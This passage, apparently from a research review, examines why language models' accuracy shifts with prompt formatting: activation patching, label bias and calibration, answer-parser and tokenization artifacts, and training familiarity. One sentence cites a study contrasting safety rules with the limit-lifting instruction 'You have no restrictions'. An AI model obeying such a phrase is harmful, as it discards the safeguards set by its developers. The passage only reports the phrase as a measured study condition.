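In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues edited only the output of the attention step in Qwen's layer 54 at the last token, replacing the output from the reworded question with the output from the original. In a first test on ReClor questions, the edit had no clear benefit on average across all rewrites. They then changed the rule for choosing a component so that it considered only failures, and tested this rule without further changes on 250 new ReClor questions. The edit repaired 13 of 27 failures. They also tried four random edits of the same size on each failure, and none of the 108 worked.

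The comparison with random edits makes it hard to explain the repairs as the effect of just any disturbance. But the sample was only 27 failures, and the average effect over all the rewrites was again close to zero. Some rewrites had improved the margin, and undoing those does harm. The edit also requires running the model on the original wording, so nobody can use it on a prompt whose better version is unknown.

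The researchers next asked the same questions with the answer options in four different orders. This tests whether a rewrite is harmful in itself, although reordering the options isn't a formatting change. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all four orders with the original wording. Of the 32 rewrites that broke an answer in at least one order, 28 did so in one order, three in two, one in three and none in all four.

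Whether a rewrite caused a failure depended on the order of the answer options. If each rewrite had a fixed "bad direction", its failures would have been expected to persist across orders. The result resembles the finding by Sclar and colleagues that the effect of a formatting edit depends on the rest of the prompt. In the displacement account, reordering the options changes both the margin and the direction that counts as harmful, since the correct letter moves from, say, B to D. A question's own correction repaired the answer in 16 of 37 attempts, while corrections from other questions with the same correct letter did so in 10 of 148, so the repair does more than push towards a letter.

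Hu and colleagues also measured how much of a rewording's effect can be reproduced by patching only the last token's state. On 601 pairs of original and reworded ReClor questions, rewording changed the margin between the correct option and its strongest rival by an average of 1.15 logits in absolute value. Inserting the last token's state from the reworded run into layer 54 of the original run changed it by 0.90. The two effects differed by 0.39 on average. Improving the linear approximation couldn't close this gap, because it comes from the rest of the prompt, which keeps its original wording during the patch. The last token held even less of the difference two layers earlier. When its state was inserted at layer 52, the resulting state at layer 54 differed from the reworded run's state by 48 percent of the displacement that rewording caused there.

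### Do equivalent inputs converge?

If a model mapped every version of a question to the same internal state, formatting would matter only in the layers before that state forms. Several studies from 2026 test whether models do this, using inputs that differ far more than two prompt formats do.

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, wrote 18 reasoning patterns, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", as English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list. They ran these versions through five models of 1.6 to 8 billion parameters and compared the internal states at the last token. The states grouped much more strongly by surface form than by meaning. Distances between states correlated at 0.43 to 0.53 with a grouping of the inputs by form, and at 0.10 to 0.20 with a grouping by reasoning pattern.

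Within this space they found a small common part. Averaging the states of each pattern over all six forms gave them ten directions along which the patterns differ and the forms hardly do. They then patched states between forms and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same:

| What they replaced | Share of top-ten tokens kept |
|---|---|
| The whole state | 44–56% |
| The ten directions of greatest variation | 60–74% |
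| The ten shared directions | 90–96% |
| Ten random directions | about 99% |

The last row shows that a high share in the third row doesn't by itself prove that the meaning transferred. Random directions contain almost nothing the model uses, so replacing them changes almost nothing. Yuan and Su correctly answer that removing the shared directions alters the output, so the model uses them, but removing the directions that separate the forms altered it more in every model. Patching whole states also worked much better between English and mathematics (65 to 73 percent) than between English and code (16 to 22 percent). Yuan and Su attribute this to a difference between describing a conclusion and computing one. Their examples suggest a simpler reason, because the English version of the pattern above states that it rains and concludes that the ground is wet, while the Python version only defines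 a function.

The models thus seem to share a representation of the reasoning across formats, but most of the internal state reflects how the reasoning is written. The next token depends on both. This is roughly what the displacement account requires, although changing a separator would presumably move the state much less than switching from prose to Python.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studies something closer to ordinary prompting. It compares prompts that describe a task with prompts that show examples of it, and patches the outputs of certain attention heads from each kind into prompts that do neither. Outputs from both kinds had similar effects, but the share of task performance they restored ranged from at least 10 percent on some tasks to 90 percent on others. Different prompts can therefore produce the same task signal in some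 heads, but on some tasks most of the performance depends on something else.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, combined 20 system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text, with 100 questions in 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts fell into five categories, including personas, safety rules and requests for a certain output format. In 14 of the models, a simple classifier identified the category from the hidden states with a mean accuracy of 97.8 percent, where chance was 21 percent, and its accuracy stayed above 85 percent at every layer. They measured how much the states changed with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 if two sets of states have the same arrangement apart from rotation and overall scale. They counted a layer as affected if the score fell below 0.95. On average, personas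 affected half of the layers and safety rules affected 7 percent.

The prompts in this study ask for different things, so the model should treat them differently. The study is still useful as a check on the format classifier of Sclar and colleagues, because information that a classifier can detect in a layer may have little influence on what the model computes there. In 16 of 17 models, replacing states in the five most affected layers with states from a run without the system prompt changed the output more than replacing those in the five least affected layers. The test used only ten coding questions per model.

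Usama and Chang also found that safety rules and the instruction "You have no restrictions" had almost the same CKA profile across layers, with a mean correlation of 0.997. They conclude that the two engage the same internal pathways. But CKA measures the amount of change, not its direction, so opposite displacements of the same size could give the same profile.

Reordering phrases can lower accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reordering*, rearranged phrases in mathematical word problems in Hindi and Malayalam, two languages with fairly free word order. All six models they tested lost accuracy. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without solved examples, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 61.8 percent in Hindi and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.6 to 25.4 percent.

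The researchers then took 132 problems that Gemma-2-9B solved in the normal order but missed in the new one, and patched states from the successful run into the failed one. Patches in layers 5 to 25 of the model's 42 restored the most answers. The states in the two runs had therefore not converged before the middle of the model, and correcting them there could still fix the answer. Later patches probably failed more often because the faulty states had already affected other tokens.

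Patching the phrases that tie a number to its object, such as "five apples", restored the correct answer more often than patching subjects, verbs or punctuation. Categories with more tokens have an advantage in this count, but if the ranking holds, the harm was concentrated in the part of the text the calculation needs, not spread evenly over the state. Changing the separators leaves such phrases in their original order, so any harm it does may well be in other tokens.

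## The view that formatting shifts answer preferences and scoring

In the accounts so far, a format change damages what the model computes about the question. Another view is that the model still has the information it needs and the error arises at the last step. The format may bias the model towards one answer whatever the question is, which researchers call label bias, or the model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring method misreads. This view is easier to test than the others, because correcting the scores should recover the lost accuracy without changing the model's internals.

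### What a shift costs

Suppose the news prompt has only two labels, "Business" and "Sports", each correct for half of the articles. Suppose also that the logit of "Business" minus the logit of "Sports" follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, centered at +1 for business articles and −1 for sports articles. The model answers "Business" when this difference is above zero, so it is right 84 percent of the time.

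Now suppose a new separator adds the same amount b to the difference for every article. Accuracy becomes

$$\text{acc}(b)=\tfrac12\left[\Phi(1+b)+\Phi(1-b)\right]$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Shift b | Business articles correct | Sports articles correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 81.2% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% |
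| 2 | 99.9% | 15.9% | 57.9% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 2.3% | 51.1% |

With a shift of 2, the model gets nearly every business article right and most sports articles wrong, for an overall accuracy of 58 percent. The shift doesn't remove any information, because a randomly chosen business article has a higher difference than a randomly chosen sports article 92 percent of the time in every row of the table. An evaluator can restore accuracy to 84 percent by counting the answer as "Business" only when the difference exceeds 2.

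How a format change affects accuracy depends on the bias already in the prompt. A format that adds a bias of 1 towards "Business" lowers accuracy from 84 to 74 percent in an unbiased prompt, but raises it from 74 to 84 percent in a prompt already biased by 1 towards "Sports". This could be one reason Sclar and colleagues found that the same kind of edit helps on one task and hurts on another.

When two labels are equally common, a shift toward one of them can't push accuracy below 50 percent, because a model that always gives the same answer is right half the time. The legal task described earlier looks like an extreme shift, since GPT-5.4 almost always answered "Yes" and was right about half the time. When some labels are rarer than others, accuracy can fall much lower. The 4.3 percent accuracy on the stereotype task with colons in the prompt could come from a strong preference for a single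 label, if that label is correct for only about 4 percent of the passages.

### Estimating the tilt with an empty question

The idea goes back to *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models with 2.7 to 175 billion parameters. It found that the models favoured labels that were frequent in the solved examples or appeared near the end of the prompt, as well as words that are common in training text. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the smallest GPT-3 labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative. On a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

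According to Zhao and colleagues, these causes typically produce a simple shift of the output distribution, as in the table above. For one sentiment prompt, the model was overconfident in "Positive", and raising the probability needed for that answer from 0.5 to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94 percent. However, none of these causes involves spacing or punctuation.

An evaluator usually has no labeled questions for finding the best cut-off, so Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration. They replaced the test question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each label. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly, but with two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 percent. For a real question, they then divided the probability of each label k by the one it got for the empty input:

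$$q_k=\frac{p_k}{p_k^{\text{N/A}}}$$

The answer is the label with the highest q. If a review has a probability of 0.58 for "Positive", q is 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative". With two labels, this moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618.

The gains varied widely. These are average accuracies with four solved examples in the prompt, in percent:

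| Task | GPT-3 size | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 175 billion | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| Film-review sentiment | 2.7 billion | 59.1 | 79.9 |
| Film-review sentiment | 175 billion | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 175 billion | 58.7 | 60.4 |

On the last task, GPT-3 stayed close to the 50 percent that guessing would give. Its original scores probably didn't separate the two answers well, and shifting them can't add information they lack.

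Zhao and colleagues also tried 15 prompt formats for classifying film reviews. Calibration raised average and worst-case accuracy and reduced the variation between formats. However, the formats included conversations, imitation web pages and different label words, and label words differ in how often they appear in the training text. Changing only the separator keeps the same label words, so it might shift preferences less.

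The empty input can also give a wrong estimate of the model's bias. With one solved film review in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5 percent without calibration. Using "the" as the empty input raised it to 69.1 percent, and using "the man." raised it to 79.4 percent. *Batch Calibration* (2023) shows a more systematic problem in tasks that compare two texts. Both texts become "N/A", and since they are identical, the model may judge that one follows from the other, which is a sensible reading of the prompt and not a bias.

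### Heads and vectors with a fixed preference

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, looked for the source of the tilt inside Llama-2-7B. They examined attention heads and the vectors that make up each feed-forward network. The output of such a network is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input:

$$\text{FFN}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i m_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

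Multiplying a vector or a head's output by the model's final matrix shows how much it raises the logit of each label word. Zhou and colleagues counted a component as biased if it met three criteria:

- Relatedness: its total contribution to the label words' logits is large.
- Bias: it raises some labels more than others.
- Low variance: its contribution hardly changes from one question to the next.

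The low-variance criterion matters most, because a useful component should also favor one label on any given question, but which label it favors should vary between questions. (The printed formula for the bias criterion sums signed deviations from an average, which always cancel to zero, so the actual computation presumably uses their absolute values.) Zhou and colleagues chose the cut-offs for the criteria on 20 labeled examples per class, using the combination that left the labels' average logits most even. Then they set the output of the biased components to zero.

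One of these components, head 29 of layer 16, explains the preference for late examples. The prompt contained one positive and one negative film review, and in either order this head put far more attention weight on the last one, regardless of the new review being classified. Head 19 of the same layer gave the two examples nearly equal weight on average, but usually gave more to the one whose label matched the new review. Its weights alone were enough to classify 35 of 40 reviews correctly. A head that always attends to the same place produces both label bias and misdirected attention, so the two are not always rival explanations.

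Masking the biased components raised average accuracy over 12 datasets from 67.1 to 70.5 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 72.5 to 75.5 percent for Llama-2-13B. On film reviews, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 87.2 to 94.5 percent, and its standard deviation across sets of solved examples fell from 6.0 points to 0.6. Masking the same eight attention heads on six tasks still raised the average from 70.8 to 74.0 percent, so some of the bias seems to be shared between tasks.

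Zhou and colleagues also varied the choice of examples, their order and the prompt format. The accuracy of Llama-2-7B varied by 8 to 26 points before masking and by less than 4 after it, so masking removed at least half of the variation. But the eight formats they tested would not count as equivalent under the grammar of Sclar and colleagues. One ends in "Sentiment: Positive", another in "It was good", and a third asks whether the review is positive and expects "Yes" or "No". No two differ only in spacing, casing or separators. Removing fixed preferences can therefore stabilize accuracy when wording and label words change, but the test leaves open whether it would do so when only the separator changes.

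### One offset across ninety prompts

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report the most detailed recent test in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one small edit that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

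The model's logits separated valid from invalid conclusions much better than its answers did. The logit of "YES" minus that of "NO" was higher for the valid conclusion in 88.7 percent of pairs. But this difference was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new cut-off on 29 of the 30 argument structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.0 percent.

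They then varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 resulting combinations whose labels had a meaning, such as "YES" and "NO", accuracy fell steadily as the average difference moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93) and was close to chance beyond about two standard deviations. The simple arithmetic gives roughly the same result. The differences for all articles together have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the predicted accuracy at a shift of two standard deviations, or 2.8, is 52 percent.

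Part of this correlation is true by construction, because a large enough offset forces the model to give one answer. It is more informative that accuracy changed two to eight times as much as the ranking of the conclusions, depending on the model. When Villuri and colleagues corrected the cut-off, the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy across prompts fell by about four fifths, from 10.7 points to 2.2. This is good evidence that a shift can cause most of a model's prompt sensitivity. However, it comes from one kind of task with two answers, from models of at most 8 billion parameters, and from changes in wording, labels and option order. The share of sensitivity to spacing or punctuation that a shift explains could be quite different.

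The correction is also specific to the prompt. A cut-off fitted for one wording gave 77 to 83 percent accuracy with another wording when the two had similar offsets, and 63 to 75 percent when their offsets differed by two standard deviations. Contextual calibration, which estimates the offset from content-free placeholder inputs, reached only 55.9 percent, and its estimates changed by two standard deviations from one placeholder to another. Placing the cut-off at the median difference worked as well as fitting it on labeled data, but this requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

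Solved examples had much the same effect as the correction. Putting four in the prompt reduced the offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9 percent, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.79). The large formatting spreads described earlier mostly come from prompts that already contain solved examples. Either the examples fail to remove such an offset in some formats, or it is not the main problem there. *RBCorr* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility, since correcting label bias in few-shot prompts with calibration sets of 100 questions produced small accuracy gains on individual datasets.

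### Choosing an answer letter

In multiple-choice tests, the label is usually a letter, and a format change can replace it with a numeral.

Zhou and colleagues found two separate preferences in Llama-2-7B on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, when the prompt contained no solved examples. The model favored the letter "A" whatever the question, and one attention head favored the first option even after the researchers reordered the options. Since "A" usually labels the first option, the two preferences usually reinforce each other. Relabeling the options with Roman numerals would replace the preference for "A" with whatever preference the model has among "I", "II" and "III", but the preference for the first position would remain. A format change could therefore alter which answers the model favors without changing how well it understands the question.

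Letters can also cause errors that no shift explains. In the remaining 30 combinations that Villuri and colleagues tested, the labels were arbitrary symbols. The model had to answer "B", for example, if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B gave valid conclusions the higher score in only 3 percent of pairs. It had separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each. Moving the cut-off left accuracy at about 50 percent. To an evaluator who saw only the answers, the model would seem unable to do the task.

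### Telling a tilt from a loss of information

*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) points out that a correction that adds the same constant to a label's score on every question can't change which questions score highest for that label. On a dataset with equally common labels, a correction can raise accuracy just by making the model use all labels equally often. The study controls for this by shuffling the corrected answers among the questions, which keeps the number of each label the same, and counts only the gain over this shuffled version as evidence that the model knew the answers.

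Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgments, has a standard way of separating the two. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the scores order the questions, and the criterion c measures the tilt. Sensitivity follows from the AUC-ROC between the two classes of question:

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\;z(\text{AUC})$$

where z is the inverse of Φ. In the arithmetic above, the AUC is 0.92 and d′ is 2 for every shift, while c changes from row to row. A negative d′ means that the scores put the questions in the wrong order, which a tilt can't cause.

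Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied this to six open base models and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states separated the texts well, but the models' answers often ranked them in reverse. Laubrock therefore argues that a miscalibrated threshold, as in the study by Villuri and colleagues, can't fully explain gaps between what a model represents and what it answers. His study concerns the effects of further training, not formatting, but d′ and c would also measure the effect of a formatting change. A format that only shifts the model toward one answer should change c but not d′.

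A result from Villuri and colleagues suggests that formatting can also damage the ranking itself. They tested the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in the usual chat format and in a plain completion format. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.887 in the chat format but only 0.60 in the plain one, which is close to chance and can't be fixed by changing the cut-off. The 4-billion-parameter model ranked answers about equally well in both formats, with an AUC of 0.979 in the chat format and 0.981 in the plain one.

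### Replies that name no valid option

When the evaluator checks the model's written answer against the expected text instead of reading the label scores directly, the format can also affect whether the reply counts at all. Single formatting edits moved accuracy by 5 points or more about twice as often under exact prefix matching as under probability ranking. The median spread over ten formats was 12 to 28 points under prefix matching, depending on the model, and 7.5 points under ranking.

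Sclar and colleagues suspected that some formats lead the model to write something that isn't an option. For each of 53 tasks and ten formats, they counted how often the output matched any valid option, right or wrong, and correlated this share with accuracy:

| Model | One solved example | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.94 | 0.93 |
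| Falcon-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For Falcon, whether a reply named an option at all nearly determined accuracy. These figures somewhat overstate the role of formatting. Only a reply that names an option can be correct, so the share of such replies and accuracy would rise together in any case. The correlation also mixes differences between formats with differences between tasks.

In one of their examples, task 296, changing the numbering of two answer options from "I." and "II." to "1." and "2." raised accuracy under prefix matching from 20.1 to 52.2 percent. The ten sentences in the same prompt also had Roman numerals, which may have confused the model. On task 213, also with two options, replacing single colons with double colons raised accuracy from 11.3 to 47.5 percent. Both edits brought accuracy to about the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they may only have made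 the model reply with one of the options, without helping it choose the right one.

The scoring rule can reverse the effect of one space. On task 317, adding a space after the double colons raised accuracy by more than 50 points under ranking, as reported earlier. Under prefix matching, in a version with a line break between the fields, the same space lowered accuracy from 54.6 to 24.5 percent. This may be because the grammar counts the space as part of the separator, so the prompt may end in a space, which would cause the tokenization problem described earlier.

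A larger model isn't necessarily less prone to this problem. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, Qwen3-8B scored 84.8 percent when it could write freely, while the 4-billion-parameter version scored 93.2 percent. Of the 8B model's 1,200 replies, 113 contained neither "YES" nor "NO". It was right on 93.7 percent of the rest, and it scored 94.3 percent when the researchers compared only the logits for "YES" and "NO", so nearly all of its apparent weakness came from how it phrased its replies.

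### The space before the answer

Ranking answer letters by probability avoids unreadable replies, but the evaluator must still choose whether to score each letter with its leading space (`␣D`) or put the space in the prompt and score the letter alone (`D`). Published evaluations use both conventions, and *Mind the Gap* compares them.

Reading `␣D` gave a higher MMLU score for all 15 models in the comparison. The gains ranged from 0.1 points for Mistral-7B to 2.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the 11-point gain on HellaSwag mentioned earlier is not typical. Even small gains can change a ranking of models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct led Qwen2.5-72B by 82.3 to 81.9 percent when the space was a separate token, but Qwen led by 83.2 to 82.6 when the space was part of the letter's token.

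The results of several prompt variations are consistent with the idea that the separate space causes the loss. When the options were labeled with numbers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.2 percent under both conventions, because its tokenizer always splits a space from a following digit, so the two prompts contain the same tokens. With five solved examples, the gain was 1.9 points. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the gain shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

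The comparison doesn't fully isolate the scoring step, since the separate space changes both the prompt the model reads and the token the evaluator checks. Laubrock avoided choosing between the two tokens by summing each answer's probabilities with and without a leading space.

The same detail matters for the delimiter experiments of Su and colleagues. Their replication instructions set the "target delimiter", the text their evaluation software puts between the prompt and the answer, to an empty string. It is normally a single space, so the software scores `B` instead of `␣B`. This may be right for the final answer, because they sent the questions as chat messages, and chat replies normally start without a space. But the solved examples would then read "Answer:B". GPT-4's splitting rule keeps the colon and the letter in one piece, so the examples would show the model `:B` while the software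 scores `B`. Su and colleagues don't discuss this.

The setting was the same for all 30 delimiters, so it can't cause differences between them by itself. But it could make the models less certain of the expected answer, and a model that is nearly undecided between answers reacts more strongly to any other change. Repeating the tests with the usual space would show whether this matters.

### GPT-4o and the answer parser

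Scoring is also a concern for the largest delimiter spread that Su and colleagues report, 45.6 points for GPT-4o on MMLU. They had no access to the model's log probabilities, so they had it write its answers and used a program to extract the letters. The software's original parser kept only the first line of each reply and didn't work properly, so they replaced it with a search pattern that accepts a letter from A to D at the start of the reply or after a phrase such as "the correct answer is".

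This pattern can miss answers because it requires a period, a space or the end of the reply after the letter, so a letter in bold type or followed by a comma would not count. It can also misread a reply that begins with the word "A", as in "A common mistake is", as option A. If a delimiter changes how GPT-4o phrases its replies, it could therefore change the score without changing which option the model chooses. Su and colleagues report accuracies but not how many replies the parser failed to read.

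Most of the spread comes from two delimiters. GPT-4o scored 33.0 percent with the question mark, 48.9 percent with the colon, and between 61.0 and 78.6 percent with the other 28. Without those two, the spread is 17.6 points, similar to Llama-3.1-70B's 16.1 on the same benchmark.

The parser probably isn't the only reason for the question mark's low score. Su and colleagues scored the four open models by probability, without a parser, and the question mark still scored 6 to 13 points below average on MMLU for all four. For GPT-4o, it scored 36 points below average. The colon was above average for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and below average for the other two open models. The exclamation mark was the best delimiter for three of the four open models but gave GPT-4o its third-lowest score. That difference could come from the model or from the way it worded its replies, and telling which would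 require reading the replies.

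## The view that models handle best the formats they were trained on

A change in formatting can affect accuracy through shifts in attention, in what tokens store, or in answer preferences, but none of these explains why a line break should work where an ampersand fails. The usual explanation is that a model reads far more text divided by line breaks than by ampersands during training, so its attention heads learn to find the start of an item after a line break, and it learns to gather information at the label words and colons of common layouts. On this view, the training data are the underlying cause of formatting effects, which occur through those internal shifts.

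The harm from a trailing space, explained earlier, is one example of a format lowering accuracy because it is rare in training. If rarity also explains the effects of separators and casing, then models should be more accurate on prompts to which they assign a higher probability, common delimiters should give higher accuracy than rare ones, and training on more formats should reduce the differences in accuracy between formats.

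### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

The direct test would be to look for each prompt in the training data. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, tried this with 108 prompts for a news-classification task and found exact matches for only nine in the training text of Meta's OPT models. They turned to perplexity instead, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. For a prompt of n tokens it is

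$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity.

Gonen and colleagues expanded a few hand-written prompts per task into roughly 100 to 180, using paraphrases by GPT-3 and translation into other languages and back. They then correlated each prompt's perplexity with its accuracy over 1,000 questions, without solved examples. A negative figure means that more predictable prompts scored higher:

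| Task | OPT-175B | Bloom-176B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammaticality | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

Measured by squared correlation, perplexity accounts for 59 percent of the variation in OPT's accuracy between prompts on AG News, but only 4 percent on the median task. For Bloom, the median is 12 percent. The three prompts with the lowest perplexity beat the average hand-written prompt by 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, although on AG News they scored 12.5 points lower for Bloom.

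A larger problem for this view is that the prompts most familiar to OPT and Bloom overlap much more than the prompts that work best for them. On average, 7.1 of the ten prompts with the lowest perplexity for OPT were also among Bloom's ten lowest, but the two models shared only 3.1 of their ten most accurate prompts.

Nearly all of these prompts differ in wording. The exception is word translation, where prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and better scores than prompts without them. This difference accounted for part of the correlation between perplexity and score, which for OPT was −0.44 to −0.48 across all prompts but −0.28 to −0.38 among those with quotation marks. An opening quotation mark also signals that the translated word comes next, which would raise that word's probability whether or not the rest of the prompt was familiar.

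Later work has mostly extended the finding about wording. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite school mathematics problems in common and in rare words, and kept about 740 pairs that three annotators judged to have the same meaning. The common version raised accuracy from 63.6 to 71.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 80.5 to 88.8 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. But the instructions for the rare versions asked for "less common, more complex words", so those versions may be harder to understand. The paper also measures a prompt's frequency by multiplying the frequencies of its single words, so the measure can't distinguish prompts that differ only in their separators.

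Perplexity may also measure something other than familiarity. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers deleted random steps from worked examples, higher perplexity was associated with lower accuracy. This held even when the perplexity came from one model and the answers from another, GPT-4o-mini, so perplexity probably reflects how coherent the text is as well as what a particular model has seen. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), which covers 26 rewordings of the prompts for 120 tasks, found that rewording still brought gains after controlling for closeness to training data.

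### Common and rare delimiters

Su and colleagues made a count that bears directly on delimiters. In a version of Tulu 3, an open instruction-tuning dataset behind the Olmo 2 models, the line break had a share of 67 percent. However, they counted only five characters, and the 67 percent is a share of those five. The table sets the shares beside the MMLU accuracy of each character as a delimiter, in percent, and adds the exclamation mark, which they did not count:

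| Delimiter | Share of the five | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 67.5 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.0 | 80.1 |
| Vertical bar | 16.0 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 41.7 | 75.3 |
| Greater-than sign | 7.9 | 38.8 | 54.1 | 36.9 | 71.7 |
| Less-than sign | 7.8 | 40.1 | 48.1 | 45.2 | 75.3 |
| Semicolon | 0.8 | 38.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 76.5 |
| Exclamation mark | not counted | 48.0 | 65.0 | 60.2 | 80.2 |

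The line break is the best of the five separators for every model except Qwen, as the training view predicts. Among the other four, frequency is a poor guide to accuracy. The vertical bar is about 20 times as common as the semicolon, but the semicolon does better in three of the four models.

The bigger difficulty for this view is that several models do well with the exclamation mark, although they are unlikely to have seen many lists separated by it. It is the best of all 30 delimiters on MMLU for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. On commonsense-QA, Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.9 percent with the exclamation mark and 59.8 percent with the line break. The line break ranks twelfth for Qwen on MMLU, and 25th for GPT-4o, whose scores also depend on the answer parser.

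The view could still fit the evidence if what a character usually means after an answer matters more than how often it occurs. "Answer: B!" looks confident and "Answer: B?" looks doubtful, and the question mark is among the worst delimiters for several models. This is a guess, though, and it wouldn't explain why Qwen scores 58.0 percent with an opening parenthesis but 41.5 percent with a hash sign.

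The count is also weak evidence. None of the tested models is an Olmo model, and instruction data are a tiny part of a model's training data. The count probably includes line breaks between paragraphs and angle brackets in code, which show little about how often each character separates solved examples. The view also doesn't easily explain why good formats transfer poorly, even between models in one family, which share much of their training data.

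### Training on more formats

If models handle familiar formats best, instruction-tuned models should do better with the chat template, the markers around the user's and the model's turns that they see throughout instruction tuning. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that adding the template raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 84.5 to 91.0 percent in English and from 33.5 to 80.5 percent in a version with symbols. Accuracy was the share of exactly correct next tokens, so some of the gain may come from the form of the reply. The benefit also isn't universal. In the logic task described earlier, Qwen3-4B ranked answers equally well with and without its chat format.

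A training experiment gives better evidence, because the experimenter controls which formats the model has seen. For the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained two small base models on 48 datasets and varied the number of templates per dataset. The table gives the gap between the best and worst template in points of Rouge-L, a score for how closely the generated text matches the reference answer. "Trained tasks" are new questions from the training datasets, in templates that the models in the last two rows saw during training. "New tasks" are 11 other datasets with their own templates.

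| Templates per dataset in training | Llama-3.2-1B, trained tasks | Qwen3-0.6B, trained tasks | Llama-3.2-1B, new tasks | Qwen3-0.6B, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 36.2 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 30.7 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 25.6 |
| 5.3 on average | 6.2 | 7.0 | 31.4 | 19.6 |
| 6.3 on average | 6.9 | 7.2 | 25.5 | 18.4 |

On the trained tasks the gap shrank by about two thirds, mostly because the worst templates improved. On new tasks it shrank by less than a third and remained large. Models therefore handle the templates they trained on much better, but most of this benefit doesn't extend to unfamiliar tasks and templates. The templates are mostly rewordings with some changes of structure, so the effect of separators alone is unknown. Runs with more templates also took more training steps, although Sadrieh saw no gain from longer training in early tests.

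Another of Sadrieh's results counts against the idea that a template is simply familiar or unfamiliar to a model. For each question, take the difference between its score under its best and its worst template, and average this over questions to get the local span. The global span is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores. The share of the per-question variation that no fixed ranking of templates can explain is then

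$$\rho=1-\frac{\text{span}_{\text{global}}}{\text{span}_{\text{local}}}$$

If template A gets only the first of two questions right and template B only the second, each question has a span of 1, but both templates average 50 percent, so ρ is 1. If A got both questions right and B neither, ρ would be 0. Across four models and the 11 new datasets, ρ averaged 54 percent. Some of this variation will come from questions on which the model was nearly undecided, where almost any change can flip the answer. But a template that is good because it was common in training should help on most questions, and more than half of the variation doesn't fit that pattern.

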